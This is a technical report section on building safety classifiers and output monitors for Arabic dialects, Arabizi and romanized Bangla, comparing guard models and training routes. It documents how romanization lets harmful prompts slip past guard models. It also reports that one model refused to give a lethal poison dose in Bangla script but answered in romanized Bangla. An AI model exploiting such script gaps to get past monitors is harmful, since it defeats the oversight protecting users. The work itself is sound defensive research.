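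To convert a word, Darwish's program lists the Arabic letters that each group of Latin letters might represent. It then forms at most ten candidate words, all from a list of 5.1 million words found in Arabic tweets, and a language model picks the one that best fits the surrounding words. The program converted 88.7 percent of words correctly, and about a third of its errors were only variant spellings or related forms. Without context, the right word ranked first for only 77.1 percent of words. For 4.9 percent of words, the right word wasn't among the candidates.

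Shazal and colleagues trained one neural network to do both jobs, character by character. It matched the reference exactly for 80.6 percent of words in new messages. This isn't directly comparable with Darwish's figure, because the messages differ and the reference follows a strict spelling convention. When the researchers checked 50 messages by hand, they judged 195 of 205 words acceptable and found no unacceptable words in 82 percent of the messages.

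Those messages averaged only four words. If each word has an independent 5 percent chance of being converted wrongly, a 20-word message has a 36 percent chance of containing no errors (0.95 to the power of 20). Most conversion errors won't change the safety label, because they affect words such as "street" or "tomorrow". The dangerous errors affect the word that makes a message harmful. An Algerian who writes *ya kalbi* may mean "my heart", as an endearment, or "my dog", as an insult. If the converter picks the wrong meaning, the classifier may flag the endearment or pass the insult.

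If an Arabic classifier catches 90 percent of harmful messages after a correct conversion, but only 30 percent when the converter gets the key word wrong, the conversion error raises the miss rate from 10 percent to 70 percent.

| Harmful messages with a spoiled key word | Caught | Missed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 5% | 87% | 13% |
| 10% | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 78% | 22% |

Word accuracy doesn't show which row applies, because an error in "the" counts as much as an error in a slur. Slang and insults may well be harder to convert than average, since they vary by dialect and are rarer in the converter's training data.

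General-purpose language models can also convert romanized text to Arabic script. Mahdi (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?*, tested seven of them on 100 Tunisian social media comments and measured the character error rate, which is the number of single-character corrections needed divided by the length of the correct text. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 0.15. Qwen 3 scored 3.16, which is possible only if its output was much longer than the correct text. Yet Gemini correctly identified the sentiment of only 46 percent of the comments, while GPT-4o Mini managed 60 percent despite a higher error rate in conversion (0.26). The ranking is uncertain because the test used only 100 comments and one annotator, but a model can evidently convert a comment correctly and still misjudge its sentiment.

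A language model might also refuse to convert unsafe text, just as the FanarGuard team found that language models often refuse to translate it.

Khullar and colleagues tested conversion and classification together, although their task was medical triage. GPT-4o converted the messages, and then GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen3-80B, labeled each one as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. The table gives weighted F1, an average in which larger classes count for more.

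| Text to classify | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Messages people wrote in native script | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Messages people wrote in Latin letters | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| The Latin-letter messages, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| The Latin-letter messages, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

The last three rows use the same messages, so they show that conversion helped both models. Even GPT-4o did better on its own conversion than on the original text. Conversion to native script also worked slightly better than translation, perhaps because translation changes more of the meaning.

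Conversion adds a delay to live monitoring. The best network in Shazal and colleagues' tests processed about 15 words a second. A version that looked up familiar words and used the network only for new ones was seven times as fast, and accuracy on the development data fell only from 84.2 to 82.9 percent. The network also uses the next word as context, so a streaming monitor would have to wait for that word before classifying the current one.

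### Letters and bytes instead of whole words

Another remedy is to build the classifier from units smaller than words, as Boucherit and Abainia suggested for Algerian. *Galb*, *gelb* and *guelb*, for example, all begin with *g* and end in *lb*.

Character-level models have a good record on Arabic script. Mubarak and colleagues note that researchers adopted them partly because many tweets have creative spellings. *OSACT4 Shared Task on Offensive Language Detection* (2020) describes a system that counted sequences of two to five characters and came third in the 2020 contest on offensive language, with an F1 of 89.8.

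The evidence for romanized text is weaker. One test used a small collection of Algerian Arabizi from news comments and song lyrics. CharacterBERT, an encoder that builds each word's vector from its letters, scored an F1 of 0.25 for offensive text. DziriBERT, an ordinary encoder pretrained on more than a million Algerian tweets, scored 0.37. Exposure to the dialect seems to have mattered more than the size of the units into which the text was split.

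A byte-level model reads the numbers that a computer uses to store each character. No spelling is outside its vocabulary, but it has to process much longer sequences. Reading text as letters or bytes doesn't connect *kalb* with كلب, because the Latin and Arabic scripts have no letters in common. The model would still need romanized examples to train on and context to tell whether *kalb* means "dog" or "heart".

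### Training on Arabizi

The most direct remedy is to train on romanized text. The researchers who found the seven spellings of "heart" did this in the first study devoted to offensive language in Arabizi. They combined the Arabizi parts of four datasets and reduced the labels to offensive and not offensive. The combined dataset had 7,383 posts from Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, of which 57.5 percent were Algerian and the rest Lebanese. Only 194 of the 1,526 offensive posts were Lebanese.

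The researchers fine-tuned three encoders without converting the text. DziriBERT's pretraining tweets included some Arabizi. DarijaBERT-arabizi was pretrained on more than four million Moroccan texts, all in Arabizi. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) was pretrained on 104 languages but not specifically on Arabizi. They also trained a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier based on weighted word counts. They divided the posts into five parts and tested each classifier on every part after training it on the other four. They then tested the classifiers on the Algerian news comments and lyrics, and on 133 hateful Egyptian sentences that experts wrote for testing.

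| Classifier | Algerian posts (F1) | Lebanese posts (F1) | Algerian news comments and lyrics (F1) | Hateful Egyptian sentences caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DziriBERT | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 4% |
| DarijaBERT-arabizi | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 12% |
| mBERT | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 15% |
| SVM | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0% |

The F1 figures are for the offensive class. Across all of the researchers' own posts, DziriBERT and DarijaBERT-arabizi reached 97 percent accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.96 (0.93 when averaged over the five separate tests). So an encoder can learn to recognize offensive Arabizi without conversion, and pretraining on Arabizi helps. Some of the benefit of Moroccan and Algerian pretraining carried over to Lebanese posts. But the encoders missed well-known Lebanese obscenities, while they detected Algerian swearing more easily than any other kind of offence.

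Results on the other tests were poor. A change of dialect can't fully explain this, because the news comments and lyrics are also Algerian. That collection is also hard in itself, since even DziriBERT scored only 0.37 after training on examples from it.

With the Egyptian sentences, both the dialect and the type of text changed. Other systems still recognized many of them as hateful. Another multilingual encoder, trained on hate speech in three languages that use the Latin alphabet, caught 60.9 percent, and ChatGPT caught 75.9 percent. Those figures may overstate both systems' accuracy, because all 133 sentences are hateful and a system that flagged everything would score 100 percent. The low scores may also come from the training data, where only 6 percent of the Lebanese posts were offensive, compared with 61 percent of the posts from DziriOFN, the Algerian Facebook collection. A classifier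 could learn from this that text that doesn't look Algerian is usually harmless.

### BanglaShield: one prompt in three forms

These experiments can't isolate the effect of the script, because the texts in Latin letters and in native script come from different people. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by presenting each prompt in three forms. It takes 10,245 Bangla prompts from six public sources and sorts them into four levels: safe, offensive (insulting but not asking for harmful help), harmful (asking for low- or medium-risk help) and severe (asking for high-risk help).

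A translation model then rewrote each prompt in Latin letters, with instructions to change only the script. For a code-mixed version, the team replaced about 40 percent of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The Urdu words are in Arabic script, so this version doesn't test romanized Urdu. The team kept all versions of a prompt together in either the training set or the test set, which left 2,049 prompts for the test.

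The team gave the test prompts to six language models and three guard models. The table counts an offensive, harmful or severe prompt as missed if a system labeled it safe.

| System | Missed, Bangla script | Missed, romanized | False alarms, Bangla script | False alarms, romanized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 49.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 60.7% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
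| Command A+ | 49.2% | 87.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 54.4% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| TigerLLM (specialized in Bangla) | 47.6% | 67.4% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |

On average, the six language models missed 47.0 percent of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 63.4 percent in Latin letters. They missed 49.1 percent of code-mixed prompts, only slightly more than in Bangla script. None of the six was a leading model in late 2026, so stronger models may do better.

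The high miss rates in Bangla script are partly due to the instructions, which named the four levels without defining them. A model might reasonably label a rude question safe to answer. The missing definitions are a weaker explanation for the increase after romanization, because the prompts and labels are the same.

PolyGuard and IndicGuard miss about twice as many prompts when the text is romanized. The miss rate for severe prompts rises even more, from 16 to 45 percent for PolyGuard and from 16 to 52 percent for IndicGuard. The guards therefore miss dangerous requests they would otherwise recognize, as well as borderline insults.

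Llama Guard 3 misses slightly fewer unsafe prompts in Latin letters than in Bangla script, but it also flags far more safe ones. In Bangla script it flagged 43 percent of unsafe prompts and 1 percent of safe ones. In Latin letters it flagged 48 percent of unsafe prompts and 20 percent of safe ones, so it was worse at telling the two apart. It flagged about 138 safe prompts in Latin letters, and all but 122 of the safe prompts were ordinary complaints about products, so some of those it flagged must have been such complaints.

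Kabir and colleagues also had the six language models answer the unsafe prompts and other models judge the answers. The share of appropriate answers fell from 78.3 percent in Bangla script to 68.0 percent in Latin letters. For example, GPT-4.1 mini refused to say how much poison would kill a fox when asked in Bangla script, but named a quantity when asked in romanized Bangla.

Overall, the models helped with harmful and severe requests about as often in Latin letters (34.0 percent) as in Bangla script (35.8 percent). The rate was higher in Latin letters for four models, including GPT-4.1 mini (53.0 percent, up from 44.2). It fell sharply for Command A+ and TigerLLM, probably because they didn't understand the requests, since they also answered many of the merely offensive romanized prompts badly. These figures are less certain than the classification results because the two main judges agreed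 on whether a model had complied for only 48 percent of the answers, and a third model settled most cases.

### Training on one form and testing on another

The team then built its own classifier, also called BanglaShield, by fine-tuning the encoder MuRIL on all three forms. The classifier has 237 million parameters, far fewer than any system of publicly known size in the table. It missed at most 1 percent of unsafe prompts in any form. To find out what each form contributed, the team also trained a separate version on each form alone. The table gives macro-F1 over the four levels, on a scale of 0 to 100.

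| Tested on | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

A classifier trained on Bangla script loses 11 points on code-mixed prompts and 48 on romanized ones. Code-mixed prompts keep more than half of their Bangla words, so the classifier still finds many familiar tokens. Romanized prompts contain none of the Bangla letters it was trained on. Its score of 39.4 on romanized prompts is better than the 13 or so it would get by calling everything safe, but far too low for a monitor. A classifier trained only on romanized text loses just as much on Bangla script, so that isn't a solution either.

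MuRIL's pretraining included pairs of texts in native script and Latin letters. That evidently wasn't enough for the classifier to apply safety labels learned in one script to the other, although it may have helped the encoder learn both during fine-tuning. When trained on all three forms, the classifier lost nothing on Bangla script and scored 84.4 on romanized prompts, 4 points more than the version trained on romanized prompts alone. The team trained each version only once, and the joint version had three times as many examples, so the 4 points may not mean much, but the gap between 39.4 and 84.4 is too large for either to explain.

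### What BanglaShield's scores leave open

The romanized prompts have little of the spelling variety found in people's messages. One model wrote all of them, probably with fairly regular spelling, and nobody checked them by hand. BanglaShield was trained and tested on that model's spelling, so its score of 84.4 would probably drop on messages where people leave out vowels or spell one word in several ways.

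This objection is weaker for the other systems, which were not trained on the translation model's output. A rough comparison in the health data also suggests that machine romanization doesn't exaggerate the difficulty. On messages that people had romanized themselves, the stronger language models scored on average 1 to 8 points lower than on messages in native script. On English medical prompts that GPT-4o had translated and romanized, they lost 5.4 points on average.

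The error was different in the health messages, where the four best models labelled 25.2 percent of the non-emergencies in Latin letters as too vague to judge, compared with 12.8 percent in native script. The share of emergencies they recognized hardly changed, at 66.8 percent in native script and 65.4 percent in Latin letters. A guard model that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" cannot express this uncertainty, and PolyGuard and IndicGuard mostly answered "safe". An operator could allow a third answer that sends the message to a converter or a person who reads the language.

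BanglaShield's labels come from rules that assign whole categories of the original datasets to a level. For example, every prompt in one source's "Mental Health" category counts as harmful. If some of those prompts come from people asking for help with their own distress, the classifier learns to flag those requests. The classifier also outperforms the language models partly because it could learn these rules from more than 7,000 prompts, while they received only the names of the levels.

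The safe examples are the most serious weakness. Of the 698 safe prompts in the test, 576 are negative product reviews that the team turned into customer questions with fixed templates. In one, a customer asks how to get help from a seller after a product turned out less durable than expected. These prompts look nothing like a request for a weapon, and BanglaShield classified all 576 correctly in every form.

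Kabir and colleagues don't report the classifier's false-alarm rate, but their other figures imply one. In Bangla script, it had an F1 of 98.1 for the safe class and passed nine or ten unsafe prompts as safe, so it must have flagged about 17 safe prompts, or 2.4 percent. All 17 are among the 122 that didn't come from product reviews, a false-alarm rate of about 14 percent for that group. The same calculation for romanized text gives about 24 false alarms, or 20 percent of the 122. These rates are rough because there are so few difficult prompts, but they suggest that a nurse asking about an overdose is much more likely to set off a false alarm than a customer reviewing a broken kettle.

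BanglaShield could be tested better with existing data. Kabir and colleagues cite two collections of offensive or hateful comments that include romanized Bangla. Running BanglaShield on them would show how well it handles the spellings people choose themselves, although the comments contain insults, not requests for dangerous help.

### When the chatbot writes the romanized text

BanglaShield classifies prompts rather than the replies an output monitor has to check. The machine-made spelling may be less of a drawback for replies, because a chatbot's romanized text is machine-made too. But chatbots don't all write the same way, and some switch between scripts.

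Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gap*, asked four language models for romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada versions of 142 English questions and their answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash used other scripts in 24 of the Telugu answers, sometimes for whole paragraphs, and in 8 of the Hindi ones. Qwen3.5-35B never did this, but it returned the English answer unchanged 16 times in Telugu and 19 times in Kannada. GPT-5.5 almost never did either. In early trials, a model that wrote the question and answer separately could spell the same word differently in each.

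An output monitor for romanized text therefore has to handle native script and English too, often in the same reply. This favours joint training over a special classifier for Latin letters. In the BanglaShield tests, the version trained only on romanized prompts scored 34.6 on code-mixed prompts, its worst result.

For an operator that can retrain its classifier, joint training also has the best evidence behind it. It takes little work if labelled examples in native script already exist, because a program can romanize them and keep the labels. The main improvement to BanglaShield's recipe would be to include several spellings of each word. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes training data of this kind. It consists of about 206,000 machine-made conversions between Arabic script and Arabizi in seven dialects, generated with instructions that allowed natural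 spelling variation. About 170,000 passed quality checks. The data was meant to teach the models to convert text, but the same method could produce varied training examples for a safety classifier.

Conversion is more useful to an operator that relies on someone else's guard model and can't retrain it. PolyGuard, for example, might recover much of the performance it loses on romanized Bangla if it received the text in Bangla script, as Qwen3-80B did on the health messages. Kabir and colleagues didn't test this. The operator could also run the guard model on both the original and the converted text and act if the model flags either one. That would catch some harmful replies that the converter garbles, but it would also add the false alarms from both versions.

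## Building a classifier without labelled examples in the target variety

BanglaShield could romanize prompts that already had labels in Bangla script. But a team that wants to monitor Moroccan or Sudanese Arabic may have no labelled examples of the dialect in any script. The team can rely on a classifier trained in other languages, translate labelled examples into the dialect, translate the chatbot's replies into English, or have a language model write new examples. If it runs the chatbot itself, it can also train a classifier on the chatbot's internal activity.

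| Route | Procedure | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared representation | Train a multilingual model on labelled text in large languages, then run it on the dialect | One training run | The model barely knows the dialect or the script |
| Translated training data | Translate labelled examples, keep their labels and train on the result | Translating each example once | The translator refuses harmful items or writes in the standard language |
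| Translated outputs | Translate each reply into English and run an English classifier on it | A translation, and a delay, for every reply | The translation loses the word that made the reply harmful |
| Synthetic examples | Have a language model write harmful and harmless texts from a written policy | Generation, plus native speakers to check it | The texts are more uniform than real ones |
| Internal activations | Train a small classifier on the numbers the chatbot computes as it processes text | Access to the chatbot's internals | The chatbot itself represents the dialect poorly |

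### Relying on a shared representation

A multilingual encoder learns from ordinary text in many languages and tends to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. This similarity may allow cross-lingual transfer, in which an encoder fine-tuned on harmful and harmless prompts in Hindi can also classify prompts in Marathi without any Marathi safety labels.

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, used transfer to build a classifier for 100 languages with training data in only 13. They started from XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on text in 100 languages, and chose the 13 in four steps:

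1. They translated a set of prompts that test chatbots' safety into all 100 languages.
2. They ran the translations through XLM-R and averaged the vectors for each language, so that each language became a single point.
3. A clustering algorithm sorted the points into eight groups of neighbours.
4. They picked one or two languages with plenty of resources from each group. The result was Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese.

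They then took about 30,000 English examples with human safety labels, machine-translated them into the other 12 languages, and fine-tuned two sizes of XLM-R to answer "safe" or "unsafe". On six benchmarks, the larger version (560 million parameters) had an average F1 of 86.3 in English. In 11 smaller languages that were not in the training data, it scored between 82.6 (Icelandic) and 86.3 (Javanese).

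Training in the target language hardly improved on transfer from Hindi. A classifier trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese and 86.1 in Sindhi, while classifiers trained directly on those languages scored 84.7 and 85.6. But the Assamese and Sindhi training sets were machine translations too. The comparison suggests that translated examples add little to transfer from a related language, but it doesn't show how much examples from native speakers would add.

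Training language made a modest difference. On six Indian languages, a classifier trained on Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained on Chinese scored 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the one trained on Chinese scored less than a point higher. Training on both Hindi and Chinese gave the best average in both groups, so a team might gain more from adding languages than from choosing the best one.

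These scores overstate CREST's performance for two reasons. First, three of the six benchmarks (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and RedTeam-2K) consist entirely of harmful requests, so flagging too much does not lower a classifier's score on them. On JailbreakBench, where half of the requests are harmless, flagging everything would give an F1 of 66.7, and the larger CREST scored between 68.6 and 77.9 in the 11 new languages. Second, the non-English benchmarks are machine translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which was not machine-translated, the larger version scored only 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4. Bansal and Mishra take this as a sign of the gap between translated and natural text.

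Transfer also depends on model size. Qwen3Guard relies on transfer for most of its 119 languages and dialects. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic prompts, its average score for 30 smaller languages was 18 points below English in the 0.6-billion-parameter version and 8 points below in the 8-billion version, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Both figures count "controversial" prompts as unsafe.

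None of this carries over to a change of script, as BanglaShield's steep losses between Bangla script and Latin letters showed.

### Translating the training data

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) translated WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, into 16 languages, including Arabic and Hindi. It used TowerInstruct, a small translation model, for the nine languages that model supports, and NLLB, which covers more languages, for the rest. This produced 1.47 million examples. *PolyGuard* then added 0.43 million real exchanges in many languages from public chatbot logs.

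Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o assigned harm categories to each English example, a larger model resolved conflicts, and every translation had the same labels as its English original. PolyGuard consists of three general language models, with 0.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on this data. For each prompt and response, it predicts whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and which harm categories apply.

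A translation can inherit its original's label only if it is equally harmful. To check this, three people rated 50 examples in each language. They gave the translations an average of 81 out of 100 for quality. Their majority label for the translation almost always matched their majority label for the English (agreement was 0.94 on a scale like kappa's). The raters agreed far less with one another (0.46), so translation added little to the uncertainty already in the labels. The check did not cover any examples that dropped out during translation.

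Kumar and colleagues also trained versions on each kind of data alone. The first column below shows results on their own test set, which was translated from the same English source as the training data. The second shows the average over other multilingual safety tests, and the third shows the share of unsafe items caught in a further group of datasets.

| 7-billion version trained on | PolyGuard's own test (F1) | Other multilingual tests (F1) | Unsafe items caught elsewhere |
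|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Translated examples | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8% |
| Real conversations | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3% |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3% |

On tests other than PolyGuard's own, real conversations were as useful as translated examples, and more useful in the 8-billion version, although there were less than a third as many of them. Real conversations had an advantage because some of these tests resemble them. Even so, the first column shows the risk of both training and testing on translations, because the score mostly reflects familiarity with the source. Translation quality mattered less than one might expect. Removing the worst translations made the 7-billion version worse on most tests and the 8-billion version better.

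The Qwen team also translated its examples, but it started from a mixture of human-written and synthetic ones. It collected a few prompts for each kind of harm and had language models write more, sometimes around a given keyword such as "TNT". It paired some harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same shape, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier wouldn't treat "make" as a sign of danger. Safety-trained chatbots rarely write harmful answers, so the team got those from base models, which have had no safety training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. The team used its own translation model to translate the examples into 15 more languages.

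Thirteen languages account for about 95 percent of Qwen3Guard's training examples. The remaining examples come from the other 106 languages on its list, some of which may have none.

The "controversial" label also came from models. The team split the data in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and any example on which the two conflicted became "controversial". These may not be the examples on which people would disagree. If a dialect barely appears in the training data, the classifiers could conflict simply because they can't interpret the text reliably.

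The streaming version needed a label for each token, to show where a response turns harmful. For each opening stretch of a harmful response, the team had several models write continuations. If Qwen3Guard classified at least 85 percent of the results as unsafe or controversial, and another model also classified the opening as unsafe, the team marked that point as the start of the harm. In Moroccan Arabic, the quality of such labels would be limited by how well the models can continue and classify Moroccan text.

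### HaloGuard 1.0 and its 46 languages

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the predecessor of the monitor described earlier, reads only prompts, but its paper gives the most detailed account of translating safety data. The developers wrote a policy with 2,940 subcategories of harmful and harmless requests, and language models wrote English prompts for each one. Every harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary. For example, a request for help setting a building on fire might be paired with a question about how investigators recognize arson. These pairs were translated into 46 languages, and the final collection has about 1.26 million prompts.

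Translating both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair was essential. An early version translated only the harmful prompts, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. A team that trains on harmful prompts in Moroccan and harmless ones in English would probably get a classifier that flags Moroccan text whether or not it is harmful.

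The smaller HaloGuard 1.0, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven English benchmarks, higher than any of the larger guard models in the comparison. The next table shows its errors on prompts in other languages.

| Language group | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
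| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Indian | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The paper's text compares these false-alarm rates with an English rate of 4.3 percent from a different set of tests, which makes every group look much worse than English. In the table that lists these rates, Arabic is about level with English, and only the last two groups have noticeably higher rates.

The groups are also narrower than their names suggest. The paper's overall averages (23.9 percent false alarms and an F1 of 86.1) can be reproduced by weighting each row by its number of languages in PolyGuard's test set. Three of the groups have only one language in that set (Arabic, Hindi and Thai). So the "Indian" row apparently covers only Hindi, and the table covers 17 languages, not 46.

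The classifier flagged more than two thirds of harmless Hindi prompts even though it had been trained on Hindi. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this to a shortage of harmful examples and says that the Indian and Southeast Asian groups have the smallest share of them. But by its own figures, harmful prompts make up 28.7 percent of the Indian data and 30.1 percent of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 25.4 to 27.7 percent in the three groups that did better. Too few harmful examples would also be more likely to cause missed harmful prompts than false alarms. The cause is unknown, but the result shows that training on a language doesn't guarantee a usable classifier for it.

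### Which dialects and scripts these systems have met

A count of languages does not show whether a classifier has met the way people actually write them.

| System | Stated coverage | Arabic in the training data | Dialect in the tests | Romanized text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREST | 100 languages | Machine-translated | Only as an unlabelled part of RTP-LX | No separate results |
| PolyGuard | 17 languages | Machine-translated, plus any in the real conversations | Only as an unlabelled part of RTP-LX | No separate results |
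| Qwen3Guard | 119 languages and dialects | 4.71 percent, with no breakdown by variety | Only as an unlabelled part of RTP-LX | No separate results |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 46 languages | MSA only | None | Romanized Hindi excluded from training |

RTP-LX is a partial exception to the lack of dialect. According to Abdelnasser and colleagues, native speakers of Egyptian, Levantine and Saudi Arabic translated its Arabic prompts, so its scores reflect some dialect. But 1,000 of the 1,050 prompts have no dialect label, so nobody can calculate a separate score for Egyptian. Many of the prompts are also fragments of rude conversation, which test how well a classifier detects insults more than how well it detects harmful assistance.

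HaloGuard 1.0 deliberately excludes romanized Hindi from its translated data. The instructions to the translation model require Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, and forbid "Romanized Hinglish". This keeps the data consistent, but it leaves out the form that most Hindi speakers used in the WhatsApp health messages. The paper also lists mixed-language prompts as only partly covered.

PolyGuard's F1 on one set of prompts fell from 94.1 in English to 88.6 in a code-mixed version, on which the larger CREST model scored 92.5. Bangla is not among PolyGuard's 17 languages, so its results on BanglaShield, including the steep rise in misses on romanized prompts, also reflect transfer from other languages.

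### How translation distorts safety data

Translation changes which examples a classifier learns from. A language model may refuse to translate instructions for a weapon, and the example is then missing from the data or, worse, replaced by the text of the refusal.

PolyGuard's Arabic test set seems to contain both problems. Abdelnasser and colleagues found that the translation model had refused some of the English prompts, and that these refusals are among the set's 754 harmful Arabic prompts. A sentence such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is therefore labelled harmful, and a classifier that correctly calls it safe is scored as having missed a harmful prompt. Abdelnasser and colleagues name NLLB as the translation model, but Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-4o translated the test set. GPT-4o more likely produced the refusals, because NLLB only translates and was not trained to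 refuse requests.

Abdelnasser and colleagues dealt with refusals more carefully in SalamahBench, their own collection of harmful prompts. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to translate 8,270 prompts from MSA into Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic, then used Gemma 4 to check the 41,350 results for refusals. It found 157, or 0.4 percent. Repeated attempts, with Gemma 4 as the fallback translator, resolved all but two.

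HaloGuard 1.0 encountered far more refusals, typically losing 5 to 20 percent of harmful prompts per language, and more in under-resourced languages. The two projects used different translators and prompts, so a team should try several models on its worst examples before choosing one.

Losing a small share of the prompts can be serious if most of them concern one kind of harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts are about weapons, and the translator refuses to translate 60 of these and 40 of the other 900. The collection then loses 10 percent of its prompts overall and 60 percent of those about weapons.

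A model asked to translate a prompt may refuse in the target language, which can make the refusal hard to spot. A keyword filter in the HaloGuard project missed a refusal in Swahili, which then entered the data as a harmless prompt. The project replaced the filter with an encoder that compares each translation with 16 typical refusals. Refusals scored 0.85 to 0.95 for similarity and real translations scored 0.40 to 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separated them well.

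A translation model may also translate a harmful prompt but soften it. HaloGuard's developers had a second model reject translations that were vaguer or milder than the original. In a trial with Amharic, however, it rejected 29 of 30 translated harmful prompts that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. The developers switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, where it was most needed because translation models are weakest in those languages.

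The second distortion is that standard wording replaces dialect. *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that language models tend to turn slang into clean, formal prose. To counter this, it had the model first describe the tone of the original and then carry that tone over. This may preserve rudeness or haste, but the instructions still asked for MSA, so the result is at best casual MSA, which few people write.

The dialect text in SalamahBench is model-written. The paper converted AraSafe's unlabelled dialect prompts to MSA, then used Gemini to translate the MSA back into dialect. This replaced the Egyptian volunteers' own phrasing with Gemini's version of Egyptian. Native speakers reviewed 120 Egyptian translations, which is a useful check on one of the five dialects.

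The third distortion is that translated data omits harms specific to a place. Translating an English dataset will not produce the Lebanese use of "oak" for a liar, or a scam built around a Moroccan government form. FanarGuard required separately written questions about Arab norms because ordinary safety data did not teach them. Translation can also bring in labels that don't fit. One source for SalamahBench was adapted from a Chinese dataset by replacing the Chinese content with Arab equivalents. Abdelnasser and colleagues point out that some of these topics are sensitive in one Arab society and harmless in another.

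### Translating each reply into English

A team can translate the chatbot's replies instead of the training data. The monitor passes each reply to a translator and gives the English version to a strong English classifier. This needs no training, and the team can switch classifiers whenever a better one appears.

Bansal and Mishra offer some evidence that translating text into English before classifying it works. They tested classifiers on IndicSafe, a set of texts written for Indian languages and cultures, and on an English translation of it. The larger CREST scored 81.8 on the originals and 84.9 on the translations, so translation raised its score by about 3 points. On the translations, WalledGuard, a small English-only classifier, scored 88.1, and the larger PolyGuard scored 91.4. Bansal and Mishra didn't test either of these on the originals, so some of their lead over CREST comes from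 being better classifiers in general.

The medical triage experiment with romanized messages points the same way.

Translating every reply into English before classifying it adds cost and delay, and a streaming monitor has to wait for enough text to translate. Translation errors also matter more in a live monitor, where one bad translation can let a harmful reply through, than in training data, where it is one flawed example among thousands. If a translator renders the Moroccan Arabic insult *ya'tik al-'afiya* as a blessing, the English classifier cannot recover the insult.

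Refusals by the translator are especially dangerous. If it refuses to translate instructions for a bomb, the classifier receives an apology, labels it safe and lets the reply through. The monitor should instead treat a refusal as a reason to flag the reply, since it is some evidence of harm. A detector like the one in the HaloGuard project could do this, though it would raise a few false alarms when a translator refuses to translate harmless text.

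### Writing synthetic examples in the dialect

A team can also write a policy for its own service and have a language model generate examples directly in the dialect, including harms missing from the existing English datasets that translation relies on. HaloGuard 1.0 and part of Qwen3Guard's data use synthetic text, but HaloGuard's was generated in English and then translated into the other languages. There is less evidence for generating examples directly in a dialect.

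To build a classifier without labelled examples, a team would divide its safety policy into narrow topics and have a model write a harmful text and a harmless text with similar words for each one. A second model would remove refusals and mislabelled items, and native speakers would check a sample. The native speakers' check would account for most of the cost, because generating text is cheap.

The usual problem with generated texts is that they are too neat. A model asked for a rude message tends to write a grammatical one with correct spelling, and a classifier may learn to recognize the model's style. HaloGuard's developers gave the generating model a real prompt to imitate in length, tone and vocabulary each time. They generated both texts in a pair with the same model call so that neither had a distinctive style. For a dialect, a few hundred real messages could serve as the examples to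 imitate, even if nobody has labelled them.

An output monitor needs example replies. Developers can collect them by giving their own chatbot harmful and harmless prompts in the dialect. To get enough harmful replies, they will need a model without safety training, as the Qwen team found.

### Reading the chatbot's own activations

*OMNIGUARD* (2025) describes a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a sentence, rather than the text itself. The classifier is trained on the activations that are most alike when the same content appears in different languages. The paper reports that it accurately detects harmful prompts in many languages, including some with few resources, as well as in ciphers, images and audio. It also takes less computation to train and run than a guard model, because the chatbot has already done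 most of the processing.

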